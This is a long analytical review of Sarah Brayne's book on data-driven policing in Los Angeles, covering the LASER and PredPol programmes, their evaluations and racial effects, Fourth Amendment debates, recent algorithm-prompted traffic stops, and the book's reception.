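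The early figures for LASER were more dramatic. Homicides in Newton fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, and the company that had helped design LASER credited the programme. Its researchers compared Newton with 18 other divisions and found a significant fall in violent crime only in Newton. Brayne notes that a later evaluation by Uchida and Swatt (2015), both from the same company, found less crime in districts that used both the person-based and the place-based methods. These comparisons are better than a simple before-and-after count, but they concern one division that the designers had chosen themselves.

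LASER's results looked much weaker after the program expanded. From 2017 to 2018, violent crime fell by 5 per cent inside its patrol zones and by 4 per cent outside them. The zones did better than the surrounding area in seven divisions, and the same or worse in six. Up to a third of the recorded patrol time may have come from police cars parked at LAPD buildings inside the zones. The Inspector General could not determine from these data whether LASER had reduced crime.

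The favourable results for the two programmes all came from people with a stake in them. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of them co-founded PredPol and served as its directors. This does not make a randomised trial wrong, and they published their method in enough detail for Lum and Isaac to use it in their critique. But neither programme had an independent trial in Los Angeles.

### Who bears the cost

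Closer surveillance of existing suspects is the one of Brayne's three routes to greater inequality that depends most directly on LASER. It can happen only where police keep scores, and LASER spread from Newton to three divisions in South Los Angeles before it reached richer parts of the city. Two people with the same history could therefore be treated differently because only one lived where police kept scores. Surveillance also extended to more people unevenly for the same reason, since officers filling in cards for points also recorded companions. Galoob highlights the book's term for the result, a "ratchet effect", in which racially unequal surveillance increases without evidence that it should.

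Brayne also suspects, though she did not test this in Los Angeles, that shared databases encourage system avoidance, in which people stay away from services that keep records. Los Angeles County was planning a single identifier that would link a person's records from the police, health services, mental health care and child welfare. Officials told her the aim was to improve services, but a mother who knew that the police might see her records could still decide not to ask for help.

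According to Slobogin's review in Jotwell, the book reports that about half of the listed chronic offenders were Hispanic or Latino and another 30 per cent were Black. In the Inspector General's count of active cases, the shares were 53 and 31 per cent, and white people made up 15 per cent. Fewer than one in ten of the city's residents are Black.

The Inspector General compared the list with arrests for serious violent crime between 2012 and 2018. Of those arrested, 49 per cent were Latino, 34 per cent Black and 12 per cent white, roughly the same proportions as on the list. This is reasonable evidence that analysts did not add a large new racial skew when they chose names from the arrest records. The comparison cannot show whether the arrests matched who committed the crimes, because police also made the arrests.

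The same difficulty limits the 2018 study of PredPol. Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests on days when officers used the algorithm's maps with arrests on days when they used the analysts' maps, and found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Total arrests in each division were level or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Arrests and crime were both about twice as high inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes, and arrests per crime were no higher.

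Suppose Black people commit 25 per cent of the offences in a division but make up 40 per cent of those arrested. If their share of arrests is still 40 per cent after police start using the software, a study like this will find no new bias, even though the old unfairness remains. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not provide any guidance on whether arrests are themselves systemically biased". They also had no data on stops that ended without an arrest, the contacts that matter most to Brayne's argument.

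The trial could not have detected a slow feedback loop either. The algorithm recalculated its forecasts every day from the past year's crime, including crime recorded on the analysts' days. Any distortion that built up in the records would have affected both kinds of day and cancelled out in the comparison.

The trial and the simulations conflict less than they seem to. Lum and Isaac's simulations showed what could happen if a department used this algorithm on drug crime, with an outside survey to reveal the bias. Brantingham and colleagues' trial showed that using the algorithm for burglary and vehicle crime over several months did not noticeably change the racial mix of arrests. Neither study refutes Brayne's worry about an unfair starting point, but the trial is evidence against the stronger claim that PredPol made the racial mix of arrests worse in Los Angeles.

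### Why the programmes ended

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, published a critical report on both programmes in May 2018 and asked the Inspector General to investigate, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. According to Courthouse News, the group argued that the tools depended on data from racial profiling. The Police Commission held a special meeting that July and ordered the audit in August, the same month the LAPD suspended its list of chronic offenders. The audit came out in March 2019, and the department dropped the rest of LASER in April.

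Brayne credits community organisers with helping to end the programmes. The LAPD gave an administrative reason. "We discontinued LASER because we want to reassess the data," its chief spokesman told reporters, in a story carried by Government Technology. "It was inconsistent." The sequence of events supports Brayne, since the organisers had asked for the audit that exposed the inconsistency. But the audit also let the department abandon LASER for poor record-keeping without conceding that the programme had been unfair.

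PredPol lasted another year. In April 2020, as the pandemic strained the city's budget, the chief of police, Michel Moore, ended its use, citing the cost. The Inspector General had reported a year earlier that the LAPD was getting the software free, so the saving presumably lay in future fees or staff time. The budget may well explain the timing, but cost would have been harder to cite if the department could have shown that the software worked, and after eight years it could not. The LAPD kept Palantir, and Galoob, drawing on the book, notes that the department continued to direct surveillance at particular places after LASER ended.

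## The legal argument, the proposed reforms and the book's reception

The LAPD's bulletins on chronic offenders carried a warning that being listed did not by itself justify a stop. The warning reflects the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. An officer can briefly detain someone only with reasonable suspicion, meaning specific grounds to think the person has committed a crime or is about to. Police generally need probable cause, which requires stronger evidence, to arrest someone or search their property. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else, such as a bank, so police can often get it without a warrant.

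Brayne argues in chapter 7 that these rules no longer fit how police work. A court reviewing a stop asks what the officer knew at that moment, but the surveillance behind the stop may have gone on for years. Brayne describes this surveillance as "ongoing, cumulative, and sometimes suspicionless", in a passage quoted by the philosopher Rachel Ferguson in *Big Brother Is Watching You*. Ferguson considers Brayne's boldest claim to be that the third-party doctrine is "basically inapplicable to modern life", because hardly anyone can now communicate without passing data to a company.

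Brayne also doubts the exclusionary rule, under which courts throw out evidence that police obtained illegally. The rule helps only if a defendant challenges the evidence, and most plead guilty. It also does nothing for someone police search and then release, since there is no evidence to exclude.

Courts have moved further than Brayne's word "anachronistic" suggests. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the government generally needs a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past phone locations from a phone company. Di Bella mentions the related "mosaic theory", which holds that large-scale data collection can amount to an unreasonable search. In October 2026 a federal judge found that police had violated a driver's rights by searching plate records without a warrant, according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment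 rights* (2026). Flock supplies plate readers to police. Carscoops' *Federal Circuit Judge Rules Monthlong Warrantless License Plate Tracking Unconstitutional* (2026) appears to describe the same ruling.

Some scholars, including the law professor Orin Kerr, hope that courts can keep adjusting the Fourth Amendment case by case. Others would use administrative law, which sets rules for how an agency runs a whole programme. Administrative law suits Brayne's diagnosis better, because a programme for surveilling everyone may never produce an encounter that a court would find unlawful. Rachel Ferguson accepts much of the diagnosis but is uneasy about giving administrative law a larger role.

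### Galoob's imaginary machine

Brayne also warns that big data could help police turn weak hunches into legal grounds, or find grounds after the fact. Galoob considers these her most novel and unsettling points, and he reworks them using an imaginary program, the "Reliabalator". In his example, the police have considered everything relevant about a man and still lack reasonable suspicion. They enter the same facts into the program, which rates him suspicious enough to stop. Galoob argues that they still have no right to stop him, because the program has only repackaged evidence that was already insufficient. He calls this "bootstrapping", and thinks a court applying existing tests would very probably accept the program's result anyway.

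Galoob's argument works for the case he describes, but real software may do more than re-sort what an officer already has. Palantir can bring in records the officer hadn't seen, and some of those might be good grounds for suspicion. A tested success rate would also be new evidence. If police searched a fair sample of 100 drivers flagged by a program and found drugs in 40 of the cars, a flag would be evidence even if nobody could explain the pattern. LASER was closer to Galoob's imaginary case because its points came mostly from records already in the department's files. Galoob thinks the bulletins look a lot like bootstrapping, and he doubts that the Constitution requires the warning the LAPD put on them.

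In his other example, an officer stops a Black driver at random, which is illegal, and finds contraband in the car. Afterwards the program identifies facts unknown to the officer that would have justified the stop. Galoob calls this "backstopping" and thinks current law would almost certainly let prosecutors use the contraband. He may be too confident, because courts normally judge a stop by what the officer knew at the time. But in *Utah v. Strieff* (2016) the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use drugs found after an unlawful stop, because the officer had discovered an outstanding arrest warrant before he searched the man. A database that turns up some reason to arrest almost anyone would make it much easier to justify using evidence from unlawful stops.

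Galoob treats parallel construction as a form of backstopping with an added element of concealment, since police build a second, lawful-looking trail of evidence to hide how an investigation began. A defendant who never learns about a database search cannot ask a judge to review it. Galoob writes that Brayne's book shows the technology "increases the opportunity" for the practice, but that it would take further research to find out whether it happens. Rachel Ferguson writes less cautiously, as though police had already learned to do it. The defence lawyers who told Brayne they had no idea how their clients first came under suspicion may have faced deliberate concealment, or just police who had no duty to explain.

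### Drivers stopped after a software tip

Better evidence of concealment has since come from outside Los Angeles. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a federal programme that monitors millions of American drivers. Cameras record licence plates, and an algorithm flags journeys with a suspicious origin, destination or route. Border Patrol agents may then alert local police, who find a traffic reason to stop the car. Officers call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol tried to keep the programme out of police reports and court documents, and proposed dropping charges to protect its secrets. One said the agency had developed its pattern recognition with other agencies in Southern California about a decade earlier, around the time of Brayne's fieldwork.

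In 2022 agents noticed that a Houston man, Alek Schott, had made an overnight trip to Carrizo Springs, a Texas town near the Mexican border. At their request, Bexar County deputies stopped him on the way home, held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. The deputy who stopped him said in a deposition that the Texas traffic code has "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". An LAPD officer had told Brayne much the same about jaywalking and turn signals. The Texas deputy typically wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports on such stops, to acknowledge a tip without revealing much about it.

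Schott sued, and in September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable. The Institute for Justice, which represented him, presents the verdict as a defeat for mass surveillance in its press release, *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026). Putman (2026), in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, gives a narrower basis, that the traffic violation had not occurred and the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The difference matters because the Supreme Court held in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that a real traffic violation makes a stop lawful whatever the officer's motive. Schott's case would have been much weaker if he had actually drifted out of his lane, as the deputy claimed.

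A stop in Montana fits the definition of parallel construction more closely. Cox (2026) reports in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* that a highway patrol sergeant told Kyle Olson he had been stopped because his license plate was partly covered. A government document later showed that a Border Patrol "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Team" had analysed Olson's financial activity and prompted the stop. Olson had marijuana products in the car and was charged with drug possession and driving under the influence. He learned about the team only because he received the document during the case. When parallel construction succeeds, the defendant never sees such a document, so the known cases cannot show how common the practice is.

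Gaps in the data can also count against a driver. Grace Knowles told Stanley (2026), in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns "Suspicious"*, that an officer stopped her during a road trip in September 2025, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane. He then mentioned her "suspicious travel patterns" and showed her a map of where cameras had recorded her car. He had suspected her of lying about a visit to New Orleans because the map showed no hits there. Only Knowles's account is public, but an officer who expects the cameras to record every trip could easily make this mistake.

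Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, says that all these car stops involve parallel construction. He uses "synthetic suspicion" to describe cases where AI creates the justification for police action. This is close to Galoob's bootstrapping, but police cited traffic rules, not the software's flag, as their legal ground for stopping Schott, Olson and Knowles. The stops therefore don't show whether a court would accept a flag as reasonable suspicion. Laperruque's better example is ELITE, a tool Palantir developed for immigration enforcement. An officer testified that a raid under court review had started from an "ELITE lead", and that he did not know what data had produced it.

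Whether a flag should count depends partly on how often it is right, and the available figures vary widely. One former agent told Tau and Burke that he found contraband 85 per cent of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another former official knew of no successes based on plate patterns alone. After the search of Schott's car found nothing, the deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". The Border Patrol's parent agency says that federal law and a strict policy framework govern its use of plate readers, but it will not discuss how it uses them in operations.

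### Brayne's proposals

Brayne does not want the police to give up big data. Her final chapter makes six proposals, one of which is to slow down. Zanti takes from them the advice that an agency should first decide what it wants data for, because the aims of cutting crime, saving money and treating people fairly sometimes conflict.

Brayne would require police to obtain independent justification for a new tool before deploying it widely. LASER illustrates the need for independence. Its designers' early figures would probably have satisfied a department that wanted to expand it, and the Inspector General's audit came almost eight years after the launch. Brayne also wants regular audits by outsiders, which could start with Palantir's logs because the company says users cannot alter them.

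Brayne thinks people should be able to understand and contest the data about them that private companies hold and police use. This would help someone whose record contains a plain error, but only if they knew the record existed. The drivers in the recent cases had no reason to ask until an officer or a court document told them. A right to contest data would probably also require a duty to notify people, which police would strongly resist during an investigation.

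Other proposals would use the same tools for different purposes. Departments could use their data to hold officers accountable, though some officers, such as those who tore the antennae off their cars, would probably object. Departments could also use data to send help, such as a public health worker, instead of a patrol car. That could save lives, but Brayne's own research on system avoidance found that some people stay away from clinics because they fear being recorded. They may not welcome a health worker who got their address from a police database.

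Finally, Brayne wants departments to stop judging themselves by arrests and aim instead to solve more of the most serious crimes and reduce racial inequality. The first aim could easily become an argument for more dragnet surveillance, since plate readers help solve crimes. A department would therefore need to take the second just as seriously.

### Where reviewers and activists disagreed

Few people dispute the value of Brayne's access. Galoob calls the book "the best on-the-ground account of how technology influences policing". Slobogin, writing in Jotwell, calls it a "necessary starting place" for anyone who wants to regulate modern policing, and notes her remark that there had been almost no public research on Palantir. The law professor Andrew Ferguson told The Intercept that nobody else had seen big data policing from the inside in this way, and that probably nobody would again because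 of her success.

Reviewers differ more over whether the tools work, a question di Bella wanted the book to answer. Rachel Ferguson is more comfortable with the uncertainty and says the book left her in "healthy ambivalence". She points out that crime often fell after a department bought a new platform, but had often started falling earlier. She also credits Brayne with showing benefits, including data that can clear a suspect by placing him far from a crime. Whether the tools work matters to Brayne's argument because the public might reasonably accept some loss of privacy for a tool that prevented murders, but would have much less reason to do so otherwise.

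La Fors admires the fieldwork but wants more theory. She suggests that Michel Foucault's idea of "docile bodies", people whom constant observation trains to discipline themselves, would explain how officers come to serve their own systems. The idea seems a poor fit for officers who entered false data and gave their captain a Ouija board. Her other complaint, about Brayne's criticism that legal scholarship dwells on doctrine, has more substance. La Fors replies that some legal scholars, many of them European, already base their work on how police behave, and the work she lists includes her own research on the risk profiling of Dutch children.

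The sharpest criticism came from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, whose campaign had led to the audit of LASER. Jamie Garcia, one of its organisers, told The Intercept that it was very helpful to learn how much the LAPD was doing. "But then what?" she asked. She said she was tired of academics who discussed surveillance among themselves without bringing their findings directly to the community. Brayne replied that "transparency is the first step towards accountability", because nobody can hold an organisation to account without knowing what it does.

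The history of LASER partly supports each of them. Public information came before accountability, as Brayne says, but the coalition obtained much of it through records requests. Brayne had reassured the police that nothing she wrote would appear for years, and her book came out after LASER had ended. But her article appeared in 2017, while the programme was still running and before the coalition asked for an audit.

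Garcia and Brayne may also want different things. In *Organizing against and exposing LAPD's use of data to criminalize communities*, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition says it is committed to abolishing another police intelligence programme, whereas most of Brayne's proposals would keep the tools and govern them better. Di Bella concludes from the book that questionable practices can be removed rather than reformed, which is closer to the coalition's position.

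### The book among studies of algorithms

*Predict and Surveil* received an honorable mention for the Law and Society Association's 2021 Herbert Jacob Book Prize, according to the American Bar Foundation's *Law & Social Inquiry Affiliated Scholars Recognized with Law and Society Association 2021 Annual Awards*. Academic journals in several fields reviewed the book, including *Surveillance & Society* and *Theoretical Criminology* (Quirouette 2022).

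Before *Predict and Surveil*, Andrew Ferguson had set out the legal problems of predictive policing in *The Rise of Big Data Policing* (2017). In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks described what automated systems do to poor Americans who seek welfare or housing, and Ruha Benjamin argued in *Race After Technology* (2019) that apparently neutral technology can reproduce racial hierarchy. Brayne told The Intercept that most sociologists of criminal justice had studied the people being policed, and that she wanted to "flip the lens" and study the police. As a result, her book explains why a captain buys a tool and how a sergeant ignores it better than it describes what it is like to have a high score.

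Brayne's 2021 comparison of a police department and a criminal court, written with Angèle Christin, helps to show how far her account of discretion might apply beyond policing. Lawyers in a criminal court argue in public before a judge, yet discretion had become less visible there too. The comparison covers only two organisations, but it suggests that open proceedings do not prevent such a shift.

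More recent writing on police AI is concerned more with officers trusting software than with officers ignoring it. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, begins with Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent more than five months in jail after facial recognition software linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time, and Vagle writes that an investigation before the arrest would readily have found it. The patrol officers who told Brayne they already knew where the crime was would probably have been harder to convince. This may be because they could compare a forecast with what they knew about their own streets, while the police in North Dakota knew nothing about Lipps except the software's result and what their colleagues had told them.
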